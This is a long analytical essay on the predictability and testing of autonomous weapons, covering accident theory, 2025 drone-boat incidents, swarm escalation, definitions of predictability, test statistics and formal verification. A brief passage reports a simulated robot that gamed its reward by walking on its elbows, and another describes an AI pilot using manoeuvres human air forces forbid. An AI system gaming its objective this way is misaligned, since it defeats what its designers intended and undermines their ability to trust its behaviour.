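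An army learns little from hearing that an accident is "inevitable", because anything with a fixed chance above zero will almost certainly happen after enough attempts, whatever the weapon. The army needs to know whether to expect the accident this month or in two hundred years. Scharre's better point is about the number of opportunities. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly unit at each encounter would make about 200 such attacks in a campaign with two million encounters.

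The main reply to Perrow comes from researchers who study organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety first, train constantly, let people on the spot respond to surprises, and learn from near misses. The US Navy's submarine force is an impressive example. Between 1915 and 1963, it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that checks design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003, when an admiral reported on the programme to Congress, the Navy had lost only one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

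This record shows that the accident rate is partly a choice, which normal accident theory tends to obscure. Whether armies could make the same choice for autonomous weapons is less clear. Scharre doubts it, because even other submarine fleets have not matched the American fleet's safety record, and the Soviet and Russian accident rate is far higher. Armed forces are also not always careful with their most dangerous weapons. In 2007, a US Air Force bomber flew between two bases carrying six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know about, and nobody discovered them until the next day.

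UNIDIR adds that safety competes with other military aims. A commander who wants surprise may prefer radio silence to monitoring a weapon, and no commander wants a weapon so regular that the enemy can anticipate it. UNIDIR also questions whether a "culture of reliability" among operators can do much for a weapon that operates out of their sight. A submarine crew, by contrast, can hear a strange noise and investigate. SUBSAFE certifies a few large vessels that stay in service for decades, whereas an army that rewrote its drones' software every few weeks would have to certify the drones again each time.

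### What accidents so far can tell us

The most often cited accident happened in October 2007 at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground. During a live-fire exercise, a computerised 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung away from its line of fire and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports raised the possibility of a software fault, and the case has been a standard example of a robot weapon out of control ever since. However, the military's inquiry reportedly blamed a mechanical failure. If so, the accident is not evidence about software that selects targets badly. It still shows how quickly such a gun can do harm. Each barrel fires about nine rounds a second, so a supervisor with a stop button would have been too late for the first burst. A metal stop that kept the barrels from turning towards people would have been more useful than the button.

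The drone-boat accidents of 2025 have more to do with software. During a US Navy test in California on 23 June, an unmanned boat made by BlackSea Technologies was being towed when it suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing that boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. According to *Incident 1561* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, reports attributed the accident to human error and software failures. Someone had sent a command by mistake, and communication had broken down between the boat's own systems and the separate autonomy software. This looks like a small version of what Perrow described, with a normally harmless mistake passing through two systems that did not work together properly. But a person's command set off the accident, so it is a poor example of a machine acting alone.

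Weeks later, in another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat ran into it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* adds that the moving boat appeared to continue on its course afterwards. The two boats came from rival companies, so the collision was not caused by a single fault in shared software. The stall alone would probably have done no damage, but another boat was moving fast through the same water and nobody stopped it in time.

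Shared software seems to have mattered more in a May 2025 Navy exercise with 30 drone boats, which relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. As the boats launched, they rejected their inputs and went idle, and personnel worked until nine the next morning towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to Anduril, relays this account from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). Four sailors raised concerns in a follow-up report, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Reuters separately investigated the performance of Anduril's drones, and the company called the failures in that investigation "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. That may be fair, since tests are meant to find failures, but it is hard to judge without knowing how many there were.

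Of these cases, the idle boats are the closest to Scharre's shared fault. Many boats failed at once, but they stopped rather than attacking anything. They became a hazard to other vessels, and in a battle the Navy would have lost the use of them. Whether a shared fault leaves a fleet drifting or causes forty wrongful attacks depends largely on what designers program the software to do in a situation it cannot handle.

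None of these accidents involved a fleet making repeated wrongful attacks. They support Scharre's claims that complex systems fail and that copies of a system can fail together. His claim about how bad the worst case could be rests on arithmetic instead, though the arithmetic is simple and hard to dispute.

### When two automated forces meet

So far, the fault has been on one side. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) consider what could happen when both sides have autonomous weapons. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and want a ban on these weapons.

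They imagine a severe political crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms close to each other. The swarm that reacts first is likely to win, so both armies let their software respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second. Then one side's software detects a false sign, perhaps a glint of sunlight that it classifies as a rocket flame, or a sudden movement by an enemy drone. Its swarm evades or shoots, the other side's software classifies this as an attack, and the exchange escalates before anyone has looked at a screen. Neither army could have tested for this, because neither has the other's software.

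During the Cold War, people had time to catch such errors. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. But the flight time of ballistic missiles, which Altmann and Sauer put at 10 to 30 minutes, left room for someone to doubt the machine, and two swarms a few hundred metres apart would leave none. (Time to think is no guarantee. The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes had minutes, and still shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.)

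Two programs can produce an absurd result together even if each follows a sensible rule. Altmann and Sauer give the example of a biology textbook whose price reached $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. If one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more, each round multiplies the price by $0.99 \times 1.25 \approx 1.24$, and a $50 book costs about $420 after ten rounds. If the second program added only 1%, the price would barely change. Swarms could behave in the same way. An army can choose how strongly its own swarm responds to an attack, but it won't know how strongly the enemy's will respond. If each side answers with slightly less force than it received, the exchange dies out, and if each answers with slightly more, it grows.

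Writers on this subject most often draw a comparison with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% within minutes. According to the first official report, one automated sale that would normally have taken several hours went through in 20 minutes and set off a chain of reactions among high-speed trading programs. Other researchers disputed this, and in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined. The crash shows that fast programs can make a disturbance much worse, but it is weaker evidence that they can start one by themselves. If the trader tricked the programs, the crash is also partly an example of capture.

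Scharre stresses, as do Altmann and Sauer, that war has no equivalent of a stock exchange's "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, or of an authority that can impose them on everyone. Circuit breakers trip often, including more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Markets also recovered most of the losses of 6 May 2010 the same afternoon, but the sinking of a ship cannot be undone.

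Other differences make war less prone to a flash crash than a market. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, but a drone has to fly to its target and can explode only once. Two swarms that attack each other by mistake will soon run out of drones. That clash would become a war only after further decisions, such as launching missiles from distant bases, and governments still make those decisions unless they have automated them too. Altmann and Sauer also accept that their mechanism requires both sides to have autonomous weapons.

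Even so, a clash that ends in two minutes could push leaders towards war. They would see wreckage and perhaps dead sailors, and might not believe an enemy who blamed a software error. This is most likely with weapons that armies can send on patrol. As Scharre observes, launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because it never comes back. An armed drone can patrol a tense border every day for a month and return each evening, so if it may attack without human approval, its owners have left the decision to start fighting to its software.

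Armies could install their own circuit breakers, such as programming a swarm to withdraw if it cannot reach a commander. But an army that does this alone is at a disadvantage if the enemy's swarm stays and fights. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement between the leading powers to keep their swarms from interacting, or to put nuclear weapons off limits to the swarms. They think such an agreement is unlikely because each country would have to give up too much of what made the weapons attractive.

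## What predictability means, and what it does not

A commander who cannot call a weapon back has to rely on what she knew when she launched it. How well that works depends on the weapon's predictability, or how well people can foresee its behaviour and effects in the conditions where they use it. Almost everyone who argues about autonomous weapons wants them to be predictable, but UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020) notes "significant ambiguity" about what the word means. The same weapon can be predictable in one sense and unpredictable in another, so two people who disagree about whether it is predictable may both be right.

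### The machine and its surroundings

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) separates technical from operational predictability. A technically predictable system performs consistently, so its past behaviour is a good guide to its future behaviour. A system is operationally predictable if its users can anticipate what it will do where they deploy it. Holland Michel imagines a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone may perform consistently and almost never fail, but its users cannot predict exactly what it will do because nobody knows what is in the tunnels. Every autonomous system has some operational unpredictability, even when nothing goes wrong. This hardly matters for a mapping drone, but if the drone carried a grenade and selected its own targets, its users could not foresee who would die.

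The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) makes a similar distinction. Predictability in the broad sense means knowing what will result from activating a weapon in particular circumstances. In the narrow sense, it means knowing how the weapon does its task. A munition that attacks only one type of radar signal is highly predictable in the narrow sense, but its user still doesn't know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be nearby. The ICRC considers all autonomous weapons unpredictable in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger them.

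Machine learning can make a weapon unpredictable in the narrow sense as well. A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, rather than having engineers write them as in conventional software, so the engineers may not know what it has learned. The ICRC gives the example of a simulated six-legged robot that was rewarded for walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

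These two divisions overlap but do not match exactly, because Holland Michel's technical predictability concerns performance, while the ICRC's narrow sense concerns process. A neural network that gives the right answer in test after test, though nobody can say how, could be technically predictable and still unpredictable in the ICRC's narrow sense.

The broad sense matters most for control, since people want to control what a weapon does to the world. All autonomous weapons are unpredictable in this sense, but that fact alone does little to show which uses should cause concern. A long search over a city is likely to worry people, for example, while a short search over empty sea is not, though both are unpredictable. The ICRC itself says that users can make the consequences more predictable by limiting the task, the area and the time, and that the air and the deep sea are generally simpler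 environments than land.

Correct behaviour can also be unpredictable. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as how far one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and they apply it to both correct and incorrect outcomes. Suppose a munition destroys a genuine enemy radar, as its designers intended, but the commander had been leaving that radar alone because her side was learning from its signals. The weapon made no error, but she would have wanted to know beforehand that it would attack the radar.

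### Error rates and single attacks

An army can know accurately how often a weapon errs and still be unable to say whether the next attack will be an error. Suppose a munition hits the wrong object with probability $p$, independently in each attack. In $n$ attacks, the expected number of errors is $np$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. If $p$ is 2% and the army launches 500 munitions, it should expect 10 errors, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the total will usually fall between 4 and 16. This forecast is useful to someone planning a campaign, but much less useful to an officer about to launch one munition near a school, who knows only that it has a 2% chance of hitting the wrong object.

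Even those odds may be wrong for her, because an overall rate averages over different conditions. If the munition errs in 0.5% of attacks in open country and 8% of attacks in towns, and four-fifths of the test attacks took place in open country, the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 8\% = 2\%.$$

An officer who launches it over a town faces four times the published risk. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, recommends asking whether a system is reliable for a given task and a given user, and not whether it is reliable in general. What the officer knows about the place can improve the forecast further. If she has good evidence that nothing in the search area resembles the target except the target, the chance of an error in this particular attack may be close to zero. (How engineers might establish such figures is the subject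 of the next section.)

### Reliability, determinism, understandability and explainability

Official statements often group predictability with other qualities. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, finds that "transparency" can cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. A government that promises transparent weapons could therefore mean almost any of these, and a weapon with one of these qualities may lack another.

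Reliability is how often a weapon performs its task correctly under stated conditions. A reliable weapon can still be unpredictable. The ICRC's example is an anti-personnel landmine that explodes every time something heavy enough presses on it, though the soldier who buries it does not know whether it will kill an enemy scout or a farmer. The ICRC says this kind of unpredictability led to the 1997 treaty banning these mines. Weapons can also be unreliable but fairly predictable. If one in five of an army's old shells fails to explode, a battery that needs about twenty explosions can fire twenty-five.

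A program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Such a program can still surprise people. Many existing air defences run on fixed rules of this sort, firing at any object whose speed and path fall within set ranges. An engineer can work out on paper what the program will do with any given radar track, but can't list every track it will ever receive. A damaged friendly jet diving for its runway, for example, might produce a track that falls within the set ranges. Surprises can also come from the interactions between parts that Perrow described, and Conn (2025) adds that people may then struggle to trace the cause.

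Prediction also has a mathematical limit. In the 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, such as ever issuing a particular command. Engineers can still prove such properties for particular programs, especially simple ones. A weapon that behaves randomly can also still be predictable in the ways that matter. A torpedo that searches along a random path will take a different route each time, but if an enemy frigate is the only vessel in range, its users know that the frigate is the only vessel it can hit.

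Understandability is how well the people involved can understand why a system behaves as it does. Suppose a neural network correctly labels 9,900 out of 10,000 new photographs of vehicles. Its makers can predict that it will get about 99% of similar photographs right, even if they have no idea what makes it label something a tank. But if it has been relying on the churned mud behind the tanks, it will do worse when the ground is dry, and its makers couldn't have learned this from its record. Understanding a system therefore helps people judge how far they can trust a good record, though it isn't enough by itself, since people can understand exactly how a landmine works and still not know who will set it off.

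Explainability is whether people can find out why a system produced a particular output, usually after the event. After a drone hits an ambulance, a software tool might show that the stripe along the ambulance's side counted most towards the decision. This gives investigators an explanation, but it comes too late to help the commander predict the strike. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, wants the law to require something close to explainability. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that opaque technology makes it harder both to predict outcomes and to hold people to account, and that a legal requirement would prohibit some kinds of system. Explanations seem to help accountability more directly. They improve prediction only if someone studies enough of them before the next launch to notice that stripes are a problem.

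### The case against unpredictable weapons

At the Geneva talks in April 2016, the American ethicist Wendell Wallach used predictability to argue for a broad ban. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) calls a weapon predictable if, within the limits of the task it was designed for, it behaves as people anticipate and produces the result they intend. He accepts that only a law of physics is absolutely predictable, so weapons can only be more or less predictable. In his view, engineers could judge older weapons by their reliability, and they need the further idea of predictability only because reliability is no longer enough to judge systems that learn or act with increasing autonomy.

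Wallach describes autonomous systems as complex adaptive systems, which occasionally behave in unexpected ways and can reorganise themselves suddenly when they pass a tipping point. Only exhaustive testing, which is very costly or impossible, could show whether such a system will misbehave. Each corrected error or added feature may change the system's behaviour and require more tests. If the weapon keeps learning on the battlefield, nobody can retest it fast enough. Even a low-risk autonomous weapon will therefore sometimes kill civilians or start a conflict.

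Wallach then multiplies the probability of a bad event by its consequences. Suppose an autonomous machine gun goes wrong once in 1,000 missions and kills five people each time, while an autonomous ballistic missile goes wrong once in a million missions and kills 100,000. The expected deaths per mission are 0.005 for the gun and 0.1 for the missile, so the missile is twenty times as dangerous even though it fails a thousand times less often. Wallach concludes that states must prohibit autonomous systems that can launch nuclear weapons, that deploying weapons able to alter their own programming would be foolhardy, and that a general prohibition should have few exceptions, if any.

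His argument is strong for the weapons he singles out and weaker for the broad ban. Many autonomous weapons are not adaptive in any ordinary sense. The ICRC, no friend of these weapons, says that existing ones generally use simple, rule-based software. There is also a tension between his two main steps. Multiplying probability by consequences requires a probability, and if nobody can test a weapon properly, nobody has one. What remains is an argument about ignorance, that armies should not use very destructive weapons whose failure rate they can't estimate. That seems right to me-

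 or at any rate hard to dispute- but it applies to any such weapon, autonomous or not.

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard base a different argument on responsibility. They hold that people fairly bear moral blame only for effects that they intended, caused and could understand in advance, so nobody can fairly be blamed for the effects of unpredictable behaviour. Their solution, summarised in *A Moral Bind?* (2023), is that armies may use an autonomous weapon only if someone accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including what nobody could have predicted. They call this a "moral gambit". They would allow it for non-lethal weapons but forbid it for lethal ones, because the person would be gambling with other people's lives. Enemy soldiers may be liable to attack, they argue, but can still expect not to be killed carelessly or by accident.

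This rules out fewer weapons than it may seem to, because Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by purpose, and a munition built to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal. A munition that targets radars might pass their test if its users had reduced the risk to people as far as they could, but a drone that targets infantry would fail. Taddeo has since made predictability central to a book on the ethics of AI in defence. According to Modern Diplomacy's 2026 review, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, she traces unpredictability to machine learning, the setting, and the way people and machines work together.

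### Soldiers, shells and missiles

War was unpredictable before autonomous weapons. A captain who orders a platoon to clear a village does not know whom her soldiers will shoot, and a gunner does not know exactly where a shell will land. Leveringhaus, a political philosopher, finds that some of the usual ethical objections to autonomous weapons do not distinguish them from established ones, but he still considers the unpredictability of autonomous weapons a problem at present. If he is right, it must differ in some way from the unpredictability of a soldier or a shell.

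A gunner picks the aim point for a shell, and if nearly all shells fall within 200 metres of it, the area of uncertainty is about an eighth of a square kilometre. A munition searching for enemy radars in a square twenty kilometres on each side could strike anywhere in 400 square kilometres, an area about 3,200 times as large. However, the shell will hit whatever is near the aim point, while the munition attacks only what its software classifies as a target. If nothing else in the square resembles an enemy radar, the munition may well be more predictable than the shell.

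*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) builds its defence of autonomous weapons on cases like this. An anti-tank weapon might attack heavy construction vehicles, but a commander who knows what the weapon looks for can foresee that mistake and keep it away from building sites. The article therefore wants people to judge particular uses of a weapon and not the weapon itself. It adds that pilots and artillery crews often can't tell whether an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, and that the law judges them on the information reasonably available to them. (A later section covers the law.)

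This is a good reply for weapons with simple, known target profiles. It depends on the systems being reliable, as the article itself says, and on the commander knowing what the weapon will confuse with a tank. She can look up a radar's signature but not what a neural network has learned to associate with tanks, so she may not know which places to avoid.

Comparing these weapons with soldiers is harder, because soldiers also choose targets by a process nobody can inspect. One suggested difference is accountability. A court can punish a soldier for a wrongful killing, and the prospect of punishment probably makes soldiers somewhat more predictable. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that often nobody can fairly be held responsible for a war crime that an autonomous weapon causes. An essay published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre replies that, for a wide class of these weapons, at least one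 person usually can be. It concedes that responsibility for some accidents is less clear, but argues that these accidents give no more reason to avoid autonomous weapons than to avoid guns and missiles. That seems a fair answer as far as ordinary weapons go, since they can't be held accountable either. Someone can also be accountable for a weapon that is unpredictable. An officer who knowingly launches one is to blame for launching it, but that does not make the people it hits any safer.

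The shared faults described earlier make a bigger difference. IDA, a research institute that works for the US Defense Department, also expects machines with the same design and training to fail in identical ways. The forecast of 4 to 16 errors in 500 attacks depended on errors being independent, so a shared fault would make it useless. Ordinary ammunition has a milder version of this problem, since a factory can produce a bad batch of fuses. But a bad fuse usually makes a shell explode early, late or not at all, somewhere near where the gunner aimed it.

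The kind of error probably matters most. The ICRC says that image-recognition systems do not understand meaning or context and so make "mistakes that a human never would". A captain has a fair idea of how her soldiers might go wrong because she is human too. She knows that a frightened private might take a farmer's hoe for a rifle at dusk, so she can warn the platoon that people will be working in the fields. She has no comparable sense of what a neural network might take for a rifle. IDA also says that armies have relied on training and common sense to prevent many failures, and will have to test machines for those failures explicitly.

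Armies could narrow this gap with experience. Gunners learned how shells scatter by firing many of them, and operators could learn a network's unusual behaviour in the same way, provided its makers did not keep changing it. The difference between soldiers and machines therefore depends partly on how much people know about each, and it may already be small for a simple radar-homing weapon.

### Surprising the enemy

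Commanders want some unpredictability, because an enemy who can anticipate a weapon can avoid it. Often they can have this without being surprised themselves. An officer who draws tomorrow's patrol route at random and keeps it secret still knows the route herself. But when the software finds a move that nobody had thought of, it surprises the commanders too.

The best-known example comes from the board game Go, in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game shocked the expert commentators, one of whom called it "totally unthinkable", and later analysis suggested that the move had won the game. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, calls this "unpredictable brilliance". He writes mainly about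 software that advises headquarters, where a commander must decide whether to trust a plan that looks wasteful or dangerous. That commander can still reject the plan, whereas a commander using an autonomous weapon may learn of such a plan only from its result.

Simpson also describes simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won five to nil. The AI tended strongly to fire while flying straight at its opponent. Human pilots avoid this because it is extremely dangerous, and their air forces forbid it in training. It is unclear how well the result would carry over to real combat, but the manoeuvre would surprise a nearby friendly pilot as much as an enemy.

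The ICRC compares software that learns by trial and error to a drop of water landing on an unfamiliar mountain. The drop will end up in the lake below, but nobody can say by what route. This comparison helps separate harmless surprises from dangerous ones, because the route doesn't matter if the slopes are empty. When a missile weaves at random on its way to a known warship, its user is likewise uncertain only about the path. But a weapon that is free to find its own way of "weakening the enemy" might surprise its user in what it attacks and when, which matters to the people who could be harmed.

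Commanders can therefore let a weapon choose its own movements while fixing what it may attack, where and when. Such limits have drawbacks. If an air force allowed head-on attacks only where it had no other aircraft nearby, it would protect its own pilots but win fewer fights. An enemy who worked out the rule could also stay close to those pilots, knowing that the weapon could not attack head-on.

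## What it would take to show that a weapon is predictable

A commander who relies on limits set before launch needs evidence that the weapon will behave as expected within them. Engineers can gather that evidence in a fairly standard order. They state the conditions the weapon is meant for, test it in those conditions, and make it able to detect when it has left them. They prove what they can about its parts, freeze the version they approved, and test again whenever someone changes it. Finally, they limit the harm it can do if they are wrong. Most of this is harder for a weapon used in war than for an airliner or a pacemaker, and harder still when the weapon relies on a large AI model. In 2026, the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic fought publicly, in part over whether anyone should trust such a model to run a weapon.

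### Stating the conditions of use

A claim that a weapon is predictable can be tested only if it names the targets, places, times, weather and enemy behaviour it covers. "Works against enemy radars" is too vague to test. For the radar-hunting munition from earlier sections, a testable claim might cover two models of radar, open country at least thirty kilometres from any airport, no heavy rain, and an enemy who switches radars off but does not imitate them. Someone must also be able to check each condition, either before launch or through the weapon's own sensors. "No civilians nearby" is not enough unless the claim also states who checks, how, and for how many minutes the result stays valid.

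Whether a weapon is predictable depends at least as much on the conditions of its use as on the weapon itself. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Saying "AI"* that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter far more. They also warn that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another. Evidence of safety may not carry over either. For example, if software has steered drones well over the last 300 metres towards a target that a pilot marked, that is little evidence of how well it would find targets on its own.

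Listing the conditions in which a weapon works was easier for rule-based air defences such as Aegis and Patriot, whose behaviour, as ARI points out, engineers can in principle specify completely. The makers of a trained network can list the conditions in which they collected data, but that is not a list of the conditions in which the network works. ARI wants Congress to make developers document their training data, known failure modes and suitable uses before they win a contract. This documentation seems worth having, although it would leave out any failure modes that nobody has found yet.

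The number of combinations of conditions grows quickly. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather, three times of day, six types of target and five enemy countermeasures make 1,800 combinations, and a weapon could work in all but one of them.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a weapon fails with probability $p$ in each test, and that the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find what a clean run rules out, testers look for the failure rate at which such a run would be only 5% likely:

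$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a weapon completes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
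|---|---|
| 20 | above 14% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 3,000 | above 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the limit from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so 30,000 tests with one failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 6,300. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 47,000 tests with no second failure.

At a hypothetical price of $100,000 per munition, 30,000 live firings would cost $3 billion. No army will pay that, but testers have cheaper methods. They can fly the sensor and software on a crewed aircraft, with no warhead, and record what the munition would have attacked. This exposes the software to real fields, roads and lorries, though it does not test the fuse or the final dive. Simulation is cheaper still and can supply millions of runs, but all of them share the simulation's mistakes. If it models radar reflections from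 wet roads incorrectly, extra runs will not make its results for wet roads more reliable.

Even real data can be worth much less than it looks, because tests are often not independent. Suppose testers collect 30,000 images on 100 flights, 300 images per flight. Images from one flight share the same light, season and landscape, so if the software gets one right it will probably get the next one right too. When $m$ images come from each flight and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the usual approximation for the number of independent tests they are worth is

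$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 images provide about as much evidence as 970 independent ones. If the system makes no errors on them, the testers can rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, rather than the 0.01% they could rule out if the images were independent. An army that saw only the seller's claim of "30,000 images, no errors" could overestimate the evidence thirtyfold.

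The tests also need to cover the places where the weapon will be used. If only 300 of 30,000 independent tests took place over towns, a record with no failures rules out only failure rates above 1% in towns, even if it rules out much lower rates in open country.

### An enemy who picks the conditions

The rule of three holds only if the weapon meets the same mix of conditions in use as in testing. For a lift or a kidney machine, the mix stays roughly the same. In war, it changes as the front moves, the seasons change and buildings burn down. The enemy also changes it deliberately to make the weapon fail.

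Suppose a weapon errs in 1 in 10,000 attacks in nearly all situations, but in half of attacks in one unusual situation that makes up a thousandth of the tests. Its average error rate is about 0.06%, which looks excellent. An enemy who discovers the unusual situation will create it as often as possible, and the error rate will head towards 50%. The average was never wrong, but it described a world in which nobody was trying to beat the weapon. (The next section covers how enemies deceive sensors.)

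The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. It does not set a number of tests or a maximum failure rate, so two programmes could both comply with very different amounts of evidence. Testers can also only try the countermeasures they think of. A good team playing the enemy will find some weaknesses, but if it finds no more, the weapon may have no others or the team may have missed them.

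In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies studied how the Air Force tests AI. It found that the service did not yet have a standard, repeatable way to do this, and recommended putting a senior official in charge of it. The findings are now three years old. They show how late the work started, but may no longer describe current practice.

### How a 99% accurate classifier is wrong half the time

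Accuracy figures can mislead even when conditions stay the same. If a drone's software flags 99% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, and the drone flies over 10,000 objects of which 100 are targets, the software would flag about 99 targets and 99 other objects. About half of its flags would be wrong.

There are 100 targets, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 other objects, which is another 99. Half of its alarms are wrong, so if the drone attacked everything the software flagged, it would hit one tractor, bus or shed for every tank.

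In general, if a share $\pi$ of the objects are targets, the software flags a share $s$ of targets and a share $f$ of other objects, then the proportion of its alarms that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

With the same software, the share of the drone's target identifications that are wrong rises from 1% over an armoured column where half the objects are targets to 91% over a district where 1 in 1,000 is. The enemy could cause this change by driving its tanks away, and the drone would then be most dangerous to civilians when it had the fewest targets left to attack.

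To keep false alarms to 1% of all alarms when 1 object in 100 is a target, the same formula implies that the software could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 other objects. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would require testing it on some 30,000 independent examples of other objects, such as tractors, buses and sheds, without a false alarm.

A second look with the same sensor will often repeat the first look's mistake, because a bus that resembled a missile launcher once will probably resemble one again. Requiring two looks to agree would cut false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only if their errors were independent. A different kind of sensor helps more, since a painted roof that fools a camera may not fool a radar. The commander can also raise $\pi$ by choosing where to search, which is another reason the conditions of use matter so much.

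### What happens to recognition when conditions change

Image recognition can get worse after surprisingly small changes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known image recognition benchmark, following the original method as closely as they could. Leading programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. Software has improved a great deal since then, so the size of the drop is out of date, but the result is still a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of accuracy on new images.

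Accuracy figures for military systems are rare. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Maven software identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Those figures describe an old version of the software. The drop in snow is more informative than either of the software's scores, because an army that had tested it only on clear days would have overestimated its accuracy in snow by a factor of two.

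ARI argues that when software fails in unfamiliar conditions, neither the operator nor the program can flag the errors as they happen. That is probably too strong, because programs can detect some unfamiliar scenes.

### Noticing when the weapon has left its conditions

Some conditions are easy to monitor in flight. A munition can check its height, its clock, the quality of its satellite signal and whether its camera lens is covered in ice. It is harder to tell whether the scene below resembles anything in the training data. Engineers can't rely on the network's own confidence score, because a network may assign 98% confidence to a kind of object that was not in its training data. They usually add a separate detector that measures how far a new image lies from the training images and raises an alarm when that distance passes a threshold.

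Setting the detector's threshold again means weighing false alarms against missed scenes. Suppose 2% of scenes are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones. In 1,000 scenes, it catches 18 of the 20 unfamiliar ones and misses 2. It also flags 49 familiar scenes, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false. A commander whose drones keep turning back may well ask for a less sensitive setting, and the detector will then miss more unfamiliar scenes.

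Engineers can test the detector only on unfamiliar scenes they have thought of, so the tests may not show how it will respond to scenes they didn't anticipate. No detector can react to a change that doesn't show up in the sensor data. For example, if a school moves into an empty barracks, the roof looks the same from above.

The weapon then needs a safe fallback. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must stop or get further input from an operator. A munition with no radio link cannot get that input, so it has to stop. Stopping is easy while it is still circling with enough fuel to reach an empty field, but hard in the last second of its dive.

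### What mathematics can prove

Formal verification covers all of a weapon's behaviour, within limits, whereas testing only samples it. Engineers precisely describe a program and a property it should have, then use software to prove that the program has that property for every possible input. For our munition, they might prove that it never arms before it has flown two kilometres, never releases a second strike command, and always disarms within a fifth of a second of receiving a valid abort message. A correct proof rules out every sequence of events that would break such a rule, including one that a thousand tests could miss.

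Researchers have done this for some neural networks too. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) checked a set of small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network took in five numbers, including the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and chose one of five steering advisories. They proved, for instance, that the networks they checked would never advise that no turn was needed if the other aircraft was straight ahead and closing within stated ranges.

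They could do this because "straight ahead and closing" translates into ranges for five numbers. No one can write down exactly which arrays of a million pixels show a bus, which is why engineers use a network to recognise buses. For recognition software, engineers therefore tend to prove only that slightly brightening or blurring one particular photograph of a bus won't change the network's answer, and that proof doesn't cover other photographs of buses.

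Every proof about a weapon's effects also depends on a model of its surroundings, and I expect most such proofs would fail in war because the model doesn't match the actual surroundings.

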